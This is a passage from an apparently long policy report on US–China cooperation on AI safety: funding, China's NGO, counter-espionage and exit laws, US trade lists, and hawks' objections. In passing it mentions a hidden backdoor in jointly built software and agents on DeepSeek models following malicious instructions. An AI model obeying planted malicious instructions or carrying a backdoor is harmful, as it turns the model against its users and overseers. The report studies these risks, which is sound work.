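Records of Western grants are clearer for organisations outside China. Open Philanthropy, the American funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave $10.5 million to the RAND Corporation, a think tank in the United States, as a follow-up to support from April 2023. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, divided the money between several projects, including a new centre for research on China. The grant page does not give the centre's share. Counting that share as funding for safety organisations in China would exaggerate how much foreign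 money supports safety work there, because the centre studies China for an American think tank. The grants for the IDAIS dialogues also went to an American organisation.

Other funders of AI safety, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, also publish their grants. But grant lists normally name only the first recipient, so an American non-profit that spends part of a grant on a meeting in Shanghai or a Chinese consultant still appears as an American recipient.

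The most visible foreign funder of safety research inside China is a company, Microsoft. Concordia's 2024 report lists Microsoft Research Asia, which has its main laboratory in Beijing, among the leading safety groups. One of its teams worked with the University of Science and Technology of China on the misuse of AI in chemistry and built a set of tests for it. Microsoft paid for this as part of its ordinary research, so no foundation had to persuade anyone to do it.

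Chinese philanthropy may be starting to fund safety work. The organisers of the Tsinghua hub told their guests that its money came from neither the government nor the university. Labenz took it to be philanthropic but did not fully understand its source. EconoTimes found that general donation figures do not show how much money reaches independent researchers. A foundation that wants to support Chinese safety work therefore has trouble estimating what its money would add to the funding recipients already have.

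### Working from Singapore

Some people have tried to avoid Beijing's restrictions by working from Singapore. In 2025 two writers of a newsletter on Chinese AI, Jeffery Wang and Sarah Sun, asked for money to register a non-profit there called AI Governance Exchange. Wang had been a policy researcher at ByteDance in Beijing, and Sun was a machine-learning engineer with two physics degrees from Oxford. Their request on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, was for about $5,000:

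| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Incorporation and legal advice | $2,000 |
| A local director, whom they would hire for the purpose | $1,500 |
| Company secretary, bookkeeping and first audit | $1,000 |
| Registered address | $500 |

A further $7,000 would pay for a month of work in Singapore, and another $8,000 for stipends for both founders, who had been living on savings. The timing mattered because a major machine-learning conference and an alignment workshop were bringing Chinese and American researchers to Singapore that April, and many of them could not easily visit each other's countries.

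Wang and Sun said they chose Singapore because the Chinese government tightly controls non-profits, they would lose their neutrality if they registered in the United States, and a group in Singapore could take on projects too sensitive for a Chinese one. They planned to explain the Chinese government to Western organisations that were already talking to it, help set up hotlines and crisis procedures, and give Chinese developers material such as the European Union's code of practice for AI. They also wanted to demonstrate dangerous AI abilities in ways that would make sense to Chinese policymakers.

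The gift to RAND was 525 times as large as the full $20,000. It is unclear whether Wang and Sun raised the money. They wrote that the project was unlikely to fail because it had already helped governance teams in several countries. They also wrote that major organisations could vouch for it, but they preferred not to name them in public.

The main weakness of the Singapore model is that it gives up the access that makes Concordia useful. A new organisation registered abroad is very unlikely to get onto a Chinese standards committee, and Wang and Sun accepted this when they put international connections ahead of influence inside China. Concordia has offices in both Singapore and Beijing, so it can meet foreigners on neutral ground and keep its standing in Beijing. A separate group in Singapore adds most by taking on projects that would put a Beijing organisation at risk, such as advising foreign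 governments on how to negotiate with China.

### Building a community or paying for research

Many of the first people to work on AI safety in the West came from the effective altruism movement, whose members disagree about how to build a safety community in China. Some argue that the movement, and appeals to altruism in general, are a poor fit for the country. Many Chinese people used to see Western ideals as hypocritical. A newer view is that young Westerners are sincere but devoted to causes that cannot work, and Chinese internet users mock such people as *baizuo*, or "white left".

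These critics think earlier attempts to build a community achieved little, and they would rather fund technical research on alignment. Grants would create a group of respected Chinese scientists with a professional interest in the problem, who would gradually change elite opinion and then policy. Progress on alignment itself would be welcome but less urgent. Because each step takes years, the critics want the funding to start early.

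One reply to the critics is that the Chinese establishment may already be more receptive than they assume, since several prominent Chinese scientists signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Another is that many senior Chinese leaders trained as engineers, so they may have little patience for moral appeals but listen closely to an argument about how a complex system could fail. They can also act quickly once convinced, as when China moved almost entirely to cashless payment within a few years. This second reply supports optimism about China, but also the critics' preference for technical work.

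Concordia's history is partial evidence against the claim that community building fails. Besides its lecture series, it organised what it calls China's first fellowship on AI safety and alignment, and it has advertised jobs on effective altruism's website. It later advised on national standards. But its 2024 description of itself does not mention effective altruism, which suggests that the movement's ideas spread more easily without its name.

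The growth of university research since 2023 fits the critics' prediction that technical work would become established. It is weaker evidence for their advice to donors, because little of that growth can be traced to foreign grants. If Chinese universities expanded the field with their own money, another general grant would probably add little. A donor could do more by choosing neglected subjects. In 2024 Zhou, Ng and Tse found few Chinese papers on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) that dealt with frontier systems. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

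The Tsinghua hub may reduce the need to choose between research and community. It plans to host foreign researchers in Beijing and pay for its own students to work at safety hubs abroad, so the same money would support both papers and personal ties.

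## What legal, political and language barriers stand in the way?

The Tsinghua hub can host foreign researchers and send its own students abroad only if the Chinese and US governments allow it. Chinese police supervise foreign non-profits, Chinese agencies decide whether leading AI engineers may travel, and the United States restricts trade with some of the Chinese institutes that work on safety. A foundation with a good lawyer can get past some of these obstacles, but others will remain until one of the two governments changes its policy.

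### What a foreign foundation has to do

China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations (NGOs) took effect on 1 January 2017. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, led the drafting, according to NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law*. ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* concludes from Party and State Council discussions that the government sees foreign NGOs as a security issue first and a civil society issue second.

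The law applies to foundations, think tanks and other non-profits established abroad. The official translation, in the Beijing Public Security Bureau's *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法(英译文本)* (2018), describes two ways for them to work legally in mainland China. The first is to open a representative office, which takes four steps:

1. The NGO must have worked abroad for more than two years, and its stated purpose must benefit the public.
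2. It finds an official sponsor, a Chinese body from a list that the police publish, and gets the sponsor's approval.
3. Within 30 days it applies to the national or provincial police, with evidence of its premises, its funding and its representative's clean criminal record. The police have 60 days to decide.
4. Every year it sends the sponsor and the police a plan of its projects and spending, and later an audited report.

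The second way is to file for a temporary activity, which can last up to a year and needs no office. The NGO must have a Chinese partner that is a state body, a public institution or a recognised social organisation. Companies are not on the list, so a social enterprise such as Concordia AI may not qualify. The partner obtains any official approvals and files the papers with the police 15 days before the activity starts. The papers include the partnership agreement, the purpose and place of the activity, and the source of the money. All the money must pass through the partner's bank account.

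The second route, filing, suits a meeting of scientists in Beijing or Shanghai well, but a funder who wants to support a Chinese group for five years would have to open an office or file repeatedly.

A foreign foundation that has neither registered an office in mainland China nor filed for temporary activities there may not pay anyone in the mainland to act on its behalf, openly or covertly. The police can detain the people responsible for up to 10 days, including Chinese recipients who knowingly took the money, and can bar the foundation from the country for five years. If a funder gets the paperwork wrong, a Chinese researcher may therefore suffer more than the funder does.

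Even a registered NGO may not raise money in China or "engage in or finance profit-making or political activities". Political activities can lead to up to 15 days' detention, and the police ministry can put the NGO on an "unwelcome list" that bars it permanently. The law does not define "political", which is a problem for people who want to change regulation. The law allows foreign NGOs to work in fields including science and education, so a workshop on how to test models should be acceptable. A campaign for a frontier AI law probably would not be.

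Small grants can also fall under the law. *Overseas NGO Law FAQs* (2016), a guide written soon after the law passed, warns that the law could cover any funding of, or collaboration with, a Chinese institution or individual. This may help explain why the Western grants in public records go mostly to organisations outside China.

Foreign schools, academic organisations and institutes of natural science or engineering follow separate state rules when they cooperate with Chinese counterparts, although they too must stay out of politics. Berkeley can therefore arrange joint research with Tsinghua more easily than an American foundation can pay Tsinghua directly. Because covert financing is banned, it is less clear how far a foundation may fund such research through a university.

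### When a question could count as spying

A broader version of China's counter-espionage law took effect on 1 July 2023. The 2014 version covered state secrets and intelligence. The new version also covers other documents, data and materials related to national security, according to *China Enacts Updated Counterespionage Law, Increasing Risks for Multinationals Operating in China* by the American law firm Faegre Drinker. The law does not define China's national security or interests, according to Inquirer's *China approves wide-ranging expansion of counter-espionage law*, so officials can decide case by case what it protects.

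An engineer at a Chinese developer takes a serious risk by telling a foreign researcher that an unreleased model can break into computer networks, because that could well be information about national security. Saying that the model can't do this is probably harmless. The law therefore most strongly discourages people from sharing the results that outsiders most need. Faegre Drinker was writing for multinational companies, and a visiting academic who asks only about published papers is probably much safer.

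Two Chinese laws from 2021, one on data security and one on personal information, also limit what researchers may send abroad. A researcher who records interviews in Beijing has to check whether the recordings can legally leave the country.

### Who may leave China

In early 2025 Chinese officials told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) reports that officials worried travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States might detain executives as bargaining chips. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* cites the case of Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018 at American request. It adds that people who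 travelled anyway had to report their foreign contacts in detail on their return.

Chinese officials advised AI executives and experts not to travel to the US, but did not ban them from going. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* attributes the advice to officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province. The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* reports that it also covered American allies, which people were to visit only on urgent business, and that DeepSeek's founder had declined to attend the Paris AI summit.

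By May 2026 some people working in AI in China needed permission to travel anywhere abroad. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, says that government agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek about the requirement. The agencies chose them for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that some researchers had to hand their passports to their employers. State-owned companies and sensitive laboratories have long had such rules, but private companies mostly had not.

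A State Council regulation then gave officials a clearer legal basis for keeping people in the country. The regulation, in force since 15 September, lets ministries bar citizens from leaving if those citizens break technology export rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security (Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). It sets no maximum length for these bans, though it limits some others to three years. Officials don't have to tell the person why they are barred if doing so could affect national security.

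The regulation is narrower than some headlines suggested. It does not introduce a general requirement to get approval before leaving China, as 宋 and 管 (2026) point out in *841 号令深度解读*, an analysis from the Chinese law firm Han Kun. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that its terms were vague and that outsiders would learn how China applies them only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Two weeks after the regulation took effect, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relayed another Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips.

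These limits make meeting on neutral ground, one of the standard remedies for political tension, less effective. An engineer who needs permission for any foreign trip also needs it to visit Singapore. Moving a company there does not necessarily help either. Manus, an AI start-up, had moved to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion, yet Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of the co-founders from leaving China.

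The people most affected work at the developers, where they could change what a company tests before it releases a model. Safety organisations seem to have more freedom, since Concordia AI's delegation visited OpenAI in October 2026, after the new regulation took effect. Invitations now need more care because whoever writes a letter to support a traveller's application is responsible for its accuracy. A vague description of a workshop could cause trouble for both the host and the guest.

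Foreigners can still go to China. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, all from American policy organisations, discussed loss of control with Chinese counterparts on a visit in the spring of 2026, which they describe in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026). At WAIC that July, leaders of Chinese laboratories discussed their plans to release open models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Such trips carry risk. Chong cited the case of Min Zin, an American political analyst whom China has held since June 2026. Washington calls the detention improper, and Beijing says Min Zin is suspected of breaking Chinese law.

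### Subjects and people to avoid

The NGO law forbids foreign organisations from threatening "national reunification" or "ethnic unity", which in practice makes Taiwan and Xinjiang dangerous subjects for a Chinese partner. Taiwan is hard to leave out of a serious discussion of frontier AI because its factories make most of the advanced chips. Partners also tend to avoid military AI and political censorship, and Chinese editors cut criticism of the Party from foreign essays. Participants in a dialogue can avoid most of these problems by keeping to biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, but then they can't address the military rivalry that gives both countries a reason to hurry.

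China can bar foreign scholars for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2021 it banned a group of European and British politicians, academics and institutions from travelling to China or doing business with it, in response to Western sanctions on Chinese officials over human rights in Xinjiang. 80,000 Hours notes that the group included the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, Europe's leading think tank on China. The sanctions covered the whole institute, so they applied even to a MERICS researcher who wanted to study AI standards. The 2026 regulation requires immigration officials to enforce entry bans on foreigners on China's countermeasures lists.

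Foreign money may also discredit the people who accept it. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has documented a Chinese AI safety researcher who lost influence because of a foreign grant. But the police treat foreign NGOs as a security matter, and foreign ties can count against people in official careers. According to 80,000 Hours, more than six months of study abroad may disqualify a Chinese applicant from some public posts, such as jobs in the police. A researcher who hopes to advise a ministry therefore has reason to prefer a smaller Chinese grant to a larger American one.

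### What American trade lists forbid

The US government has put several Chinese AI organisations on its Entity List, which means nobody may send them items covered by American export rules without a licence. According to the Federal Register (2025), a committee of US departments added Zhipu, now Z.ai, and nine related companies in January 2025 on the grounds that their AI research advances China's military modernisation. In March the committee added the Beijing Academy of AI, which it accused of developing large models and chips for defence and of acquiring American goods to support the military, according to the Federal Register.

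These two were among the easiest Chinese organisations for safety advocates to reach. The academy was the partner for the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, where Zhipu's chief executive signed the statement on red lines. It also belongs to CnAISDA, so any American who deals with that network deals partly with a listed organisation. Singer and colleagues found another awkward member, a research centre under the industry ministry that says its work includes testing services for the military industry.

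The list controls goods, software and technology, but American export rules generally leave out information that is already published. An American scientist can talk to Z.ai's researchers, discuss published papers with them and sign a joint statement. Sending them advanced chips would require a licence, and sharing unpublished code or detailed technical advice might too. This matters for safety because the most useful help is often unpublished. For example, a test for whether a model can assist with a bioweapon works less well once everyone can read the questions, but keeping the questions private may bring the test under export rules.

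A separate list, "Specially Designated Nationals", is much stricter and bars Americans from providing services to the people and organisations on it. These services include peer review, editing and publishing, according to *Institutional Eligibility*, a policy of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

NeurIPS itself got these restrictions wrong in March 2026. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), its handbook linked to a broad database of sanctioned organisations, which seemed to exclude dozens of Chinese companies and institutions. Chinese scientific bodies withdrew travel funding and called for a boycott, and the organisers reversed the policy after four days. NeurIPS apologised, saying it had linked to far wider restrictions than the law required, and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers.

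Even after the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology still refused to count papers at the 2026 conference as achievements when it assessed scientists. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared that taking part would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. A legal mistake in California had given Chinese researchers a political reason to stay away, and a legal correction could no longer remove it.

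Research ties had been weakening for years before that. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint work on AI by Chinese and American researchers peaked in 2019. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that colleagues worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Giving a public talk on published work is normally legal, so part of the barrier is fear of later suspicion.

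### Visas, vetting and security clearances

Chinese students who want to work on AI safety in the West face closer checks than most of their classmates. 80,000 Hours reports that American authorities have increased their scrutiny of Chinese researchers' backgrounds. Since September 2020, Britain has required security vetting for students from China and certain other countries who apply for postgraduate courses in AI and other subjects with military uses. A professor at an American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

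But China has loosened some visa rules. Its K visa, launched in October 2025, is meant to let foreign scientists and engineers work in the country more flexibly and for longer. It could help a Western researcher join a Chinese laboratory, but the researcher might later regret joining.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has suggested that long stays in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder to get an American security clearance, the government's permission to see secret material. 80,000 Hours has heard that even a visit might rule someone out of certain Western government jobs. It also warns that people who have worked for a company on the Entity List may have trouble later.

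Working in China may make it harder to get some American jobs later, but how much harder is uncertain and varies from person to person. Someone who reported from China for a foreign newspaper will probably have less difficulty than someone who worked for a Chinese state institute. The US government also pays Americans to learn about China through its Boren Awards, which list China as a preferred country. People with Chinese citizenship or family ties to China face more risk, because some American employers look closely at such ties even for jobs that need no security clearance.

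The people who know Chinese developers best may be unable to advise Western governments on classified questions, while officials with security clearances have good reason to avoid getting to know them. Young researchers may have to choose between building relationships with Chinese developers and working on classified questions before they know which will matter more.

### Reading, interviewing and knowing who matters

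Reading Chinese documents has become the easiest part of the work. The China newsletter Sinocism used the AI model Claude to translate the 2026 travel regulation, then edited the result. Technical terms need more attention. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a glossary with side-by-side American and Chinese definitions of AI terms in national security. The glossary came out of an unofficial dialogue funded by the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, and was last updated in January 2026.

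Software cannot identify which documents or officials are important. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives newcomers a start by mapping the agencies that govern AI in both countries and profiling the Chinese officials who matter most. But such maps go out of date, and a ministry's title may not reflect its influence over AI rules.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps, but few people are in a position to conduct them. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents to study CnAISDA, but still could not establish its exact relationship with the government. A funder with no Chinese-speaking staff has little chance of working out alone whether a potential partner speaks for a ministry, advises one, or only claims to do so.

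80,000 Hours considers strong Chinese and familiarity with the culture necessary for most roles based in China. Citizenship matters most for jobs close to the government, which include research on AI governance at Chinese universities and think tanks. It matters much less for translation or for work on cooperation between China and the West, where a mix of nationalities can help. A foreigner who speaks excellent Chinese can therefore organise a dialogue, but is unlikely to advise a ministry on draft rules.

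### Which barriers can outsiders lower?

The table ranks the barriers from easiest to hardest for an outsider to lower. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much safety work each one prevents.

| Barrier | What can lower it |
|---|---|
| Reading Chinese texts and agreeing on terms | Money |
| Filing or registering under the NGO law | Money for legal help, and a willing Chinese partner |
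| Western institutions that are stricter than the law requires | Skill, mainly specialist legal advice |
| Knowing who matters and getting frank interviews | Skill, which takes years to acquire |
| Suspicion of Chinese partners who take foreign money | Skill to a small extent, otherwise politics |
| Visas, student vetting and clearances | Politics |
| Entity List restrictions | Politics, apart from licences for particular exports |
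| Exit controls and the counter-espionage law | Politics |

Funding helps most with the least important barriers. A foundation can easily pay for a glossary, but a grant won't get an engineer's passport back. Even the US government finds some of its own restrictions harder to lift than to impose. The committee that decides who is on the Entity List can add an organisation by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one.

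Expert help is more worthwhile, particularly where people avoid contact that is legal. If a lawyer can explain exactly what an American researcher may discuss with the Beijing Academy of AI, the researcher's university might allow a conversation it would otherwise forbid. With such advice, NeurIPS could have avoided its dispute.

Avoiding one barrier often creates another. Organisers who hold a meeting in China because the Chinese engineers cannot travel need a Chinese partner and a police filing, and Western participants with security clearances may stay at home. In London, people can speak more freely, but the engineers may not get permission to come. A researcher who lives in Beijing for years learns whom to talk to, but may lose the chance of a later job in a Western government. A funder can reduce this last problem by supporting several people, some who build careers in China and others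 who keep their clearances, and by paying for them to compare notes on whatever they can legally share.

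## Why do China hawks object, and what do supporters of engagement reply?

Many people in Washington think it is unwise for American researchers to have contact with Chinese scientists, even when it is legal. Some are security analysts who want the United States to win the AI race. Others belong to human rights groups and worry more about what the Chinese state does with AI. Supporters of engagement have good replies to some of these objections and weak replies to others.

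### Is Beijing's safety talk meant to slow America down?

A government can talk about AI safety without giving anything up, and it benefits if the talk persuades a rival to hold back. Sam Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), a Bitcoin Policy Institute study, argues that China is trying to slow the construction of American data centres while speeding up its own. Lyman notes that Chinese state media warn English-speaking audiences about data centres' electricity use, while the Chinese state pays up to half of its own operators' energy costs.

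The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, makes a more careful case. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) argues that Americans weigh safety against speed, while Chinese leaders mainly weigh speed against the Party's control of information and society. Its best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security, and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership and more home-grown technology, with no slowdown. Some people in China do worry about frontier risks, but they appear to have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

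The events of that month are hard to reconcile with the idea that China wants to persuade the United States to slow AI development. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had renewed their calls for the United States to coordinate with China on a slower pace. If China wanted to hold back American laboratories, it had every reason to encourage them. Instead, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Before meeting Xi Jinping, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

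Some Chinese commentators, in turn, distrust American motives. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another American attempt to contain China.

A hawk could answer that Beijing rejected the slowdown because the slowdown would have applied to China too, and that Beijing would still welcome one that applied only to America. The state media stories about data centres are consistent with that. But this is an argument against one-sided restraint, and the rules proposed in the IDAIS statements would apply to developers in both countries.

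The objection that Chinese officials can talk about safety without giving anything up is harder to answer. A speech by Xi about human control of AI does not commit any company to delay a model, and SCSP found little sign in the Chinese military's public doctrine that anyone there wants restraint. Supporters of engagement can fairly reply that speeches by American officials don't commit companies to anything either. But to show that China is serious, they need evidence that a Chinese developer or regulator has given something up for safety.

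### Does safety work leak capabilities?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a study from Oxford, sets out three ways in which joint safety research could backfire. First, some safety techniques also make models more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer. Second, tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve information that governments want to keep secret. Third, a partner who helps build shared software could hide a backdoor in it.

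Organizers can screen topics for the same three dangers. A shared form for reporting AI accidents would improve nobody's model and reveal few secrets. A detailed test of whether a model helps people make nerve agents would reveal too much, so each country would do better to write its own and compare only general methods. Discussing new training techniques would often improve the other side's models. Screening won't prevent careless remarks over dinner, but it removes the subjects on which they would do the most damage.

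Safety meetings are also a minor route for leaks. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. A developer probably learns more from this kind of distillation than from a workshop on red lines.

Sharing some safety knowledge also protects the country that shares it. In *Red Lines*, a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, Remler (2026) calls Chinese models a serious and growing threat. The report finds that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Remler sees this as a reason for the US government to test Chinese models more, and wants the Department of Commerce to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release. But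 anyone can download these models, including criminals who attack American companies, so Americans would be safer if DeepSeek fixed the problem. Chinese developers would also learn what to fix from the public assessments Remler proposes.

Information can also flow towards the United States. In July 2026, former senior American officials argued that talks on AI risk would serve national security even if they produced no agreement (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). One of them, Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking is how the United States gets "visibility into where China is going", including what succeeds and what fails.

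This reply is persuasive because it doesn't require trusting Beijing. But Chu was discussing talks between governments, and unofficial meetings help Washington in this way only if participants pass on what they learn. Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. A Chinese security official who read that could conclude that the talks were a cover for spying, and the counter-espionage law would let the official act on that conclusion. Using this argument to win over sceptics in Washington may therefore put Chinese participants in danger.

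Thorbecke's version is safer to repeat in Beijing. Thorbecke argues that each side needs to see enough of what the other fears, and what it is doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, made a similar case for sustained talks in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026). The episode also covered the two countries' shared concerns about AI-enabled hacking and biological threats.

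### Does engagement make surveillance laboratories respectable?

Human rights groups object to some of the institutions that Western scientists work with. On 8 December 2025 Strategy Risks, a business intelligence firm, and the Human Rights Foundation in New York published "Shared Labs, Shared Harm". The study used two state-backed Chinese laboratories as case studies, counted the papers each had written with foreigners, and noted which Western agencies were credited in the papers for funding. It also checked whether about 30 AI ethics centres had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI. The table draws on the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) and NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025).

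| | Zhejiang Lab | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI) |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Zhejiang's provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, in 2017 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in 2018 |
| Security ties | Partners with six military institutes | A senior scientist from the defence conglomerate CETC has run it since 2020; it works with a police research institute |
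| Example of Western work | A British programme on recognising people by how they walk | AlphaTracker, tracking software made with several American universities |

CETC built the policing system that the Chinese authorities used for mass detention in Xinjiang. The two laboratories published 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, about 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors. SAIRI's papers acknowledged the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. Britain's research funding agency gave $13 million to the University of Bath's programme on walking, which listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner. The Chinese laboratories seldom received grants directly, so they seldom went through the checks that grant recipients face.

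SAIRI is easy to confuse with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a separate institution that MERICS's *Profile* describes as a state-backed front-runner in advanced AI and increasingly in governance. The laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, also separate from SAIRI, were the two partners for the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai. Concordia AI lists both as founding members of CnAISDA. The study therefore does not show that the scientists' dialogues worked with a surveillance laboratory. But SAIRI is not far removed from AI safety work, since its founder, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also has researchers in that field.

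The study's evidence about the institutions is stronger than its evidence about the research. The ties to CETC and the police are specific and serious. But the Human Rights Foundation says AlphaTracker can continuously monitor individuals in crowds, while NTD notes that it is a tool for analysing animal behaviour. The foundation also includes medical imaging research at Stanford because it says the techniques could be extended to identifying people, which is true of much computer vision research. None of the collaborations in either account concerns AI safety.

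The authors play down espionage. They told Fox News that the main problem was the "shocking normalization" of treating laboratories with security ties as ordinary partners. They argue that no Chinese laboratory is independent, because Chinese law obliges every organisation to help the security services. That reasoning applies to a safety laboratory as much as to SAIRI.

Only two of the 30 or so ethics centres condemned Chinese abuses between 2020 and 2025. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, extends the criticism to safety advocates. It reports that AI now does much of the online censorship in China, and argues that democracies should treat civil liberties as a key part of AI safety.

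Supporters of engagement reply that they can't choose partners as freely as a university can, because the institutions that could stop a dangerous Chinese model from being released also have to serve the state. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's list of participants for its 2026 research priorities includes people from Huawei, Ant Group and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as Meta and Microsoft. Excluding every organisation with ties to the Chinese state would leave almost nobody to talk to. Organisers can instead exclude subjects such as tracking people, check each partner's links to the police and military, and publish the results. The study itself recommends human rights checks and disclosure of partnerships, which would barely hinder a dialogue on loss of control.

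Supporters of engagement have less of an answer to the charge that these meetings are silent about repression. Organisers who keep Xinjiang off the agenda to protect their Chinese partners are doing part of what the critics accuse them of. Participants can speak about repression outside the meetings, but China may then exclude them and their whole institute, as its sanctions on MERICS suggest.

### Do the same words hide opposed aims?

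In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks people who make such statements mistake shared vocabulary for shared beliefs. Colville examined the Cyberspace Administration's standards on generative AI, which took effect in November 2025. They require developers to test a model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and to update the bank at least monthly. Western developers call such testing red-teaming and use it to look for dangerous behaviour. The Chinese standards list 31 main risks, some of which match international ones, but violations of "core socialist values" come first.

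Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The answers from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models listed no programmes and described the government as working hard to protect the culture. The answer from Alibaba's Qwen listed some, but also included praise for official efforts. The sample is small, but it shows what a Chinese developer may have to build into a model to pass a safety assessment.

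Remler goes further, writing that China's AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense" but is an instrument of political control. Remler argues that when Chinese diplomats use "AI safety" abroad without defining it, they hide what it means at home. For example, Framework 2.0 lists "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks.

That is too sweeping. Even SCSP, which is tough on Beijing, acknowledges that the regulator's latest framework covers loss of control and biological risks. The Party can want AI to serve its own power and still fear an AI system that nobody controls. And Colville says that scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

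One practical reply is to use a more exact term than "safety" wherever possible. A promise to make models "safe" may commit the two sides to different things, but whether a model gives usable instructions for growing a pathogen is the same question in Chinese and English.

Even when the wording is exact, a deeper problem remains, because a method that makes a model reliably obey its developer works for whatever the developer wants. The same method could stop a Chinese model from helping a terrorist and from answering Colville's question. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to use for censorship, so organisers who take the human rights objection seriously have a reason to share those tests before they share methods of control. Colville adds that some Western lists of catastrophic AI risks include authoritarian governments using AI to shape public opinion, so the Chinese standards are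 part of the danger on those lists.

### When does an advocate become a channel of influence?

Lyman's May 2026 study is mainly about campaigns against American data centres and controls on chip exports. It describes three "vectors" of foreign influence. The first is Chinese and Russian state media. The second is a network of American non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who, according to The Washington Times (2026), denies working at the Party's direction. The third is money from foreign billionaires, mainly Swiss and British, to American advocacy groups.

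The institute has its own interests here. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) describes it as a non-profit devoted mainly to advocating for the crypto industry, and the institute has spent two years arguing for American leadership in computing infrastructure. Lyman used to work for Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company, and then for Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. These interests are a reason to check what the evidence supports, though they don't make the findings false.

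The study documents that state media and Singham's network oppose American data centres or chip controls. It does not show that they caused the public opposition or coordinated with the European donors, and Lyman leaves the question of formal coordination to investigators. Michigan Public found little direct evidence of a campaign. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution and other specialists doubted that Beijing was directly involved. Another version of that article, *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, reports that Graphika, a social media analysis firm, had tracked the debate for a year without seeing large-scale organised influence.

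Some covert activity did take place. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to write posts about data centres and tariffs. OpenAI had banned both groups. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that the campaigns did not appear to have worked.

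Members of Congress acted on Lyman's study within weeks:

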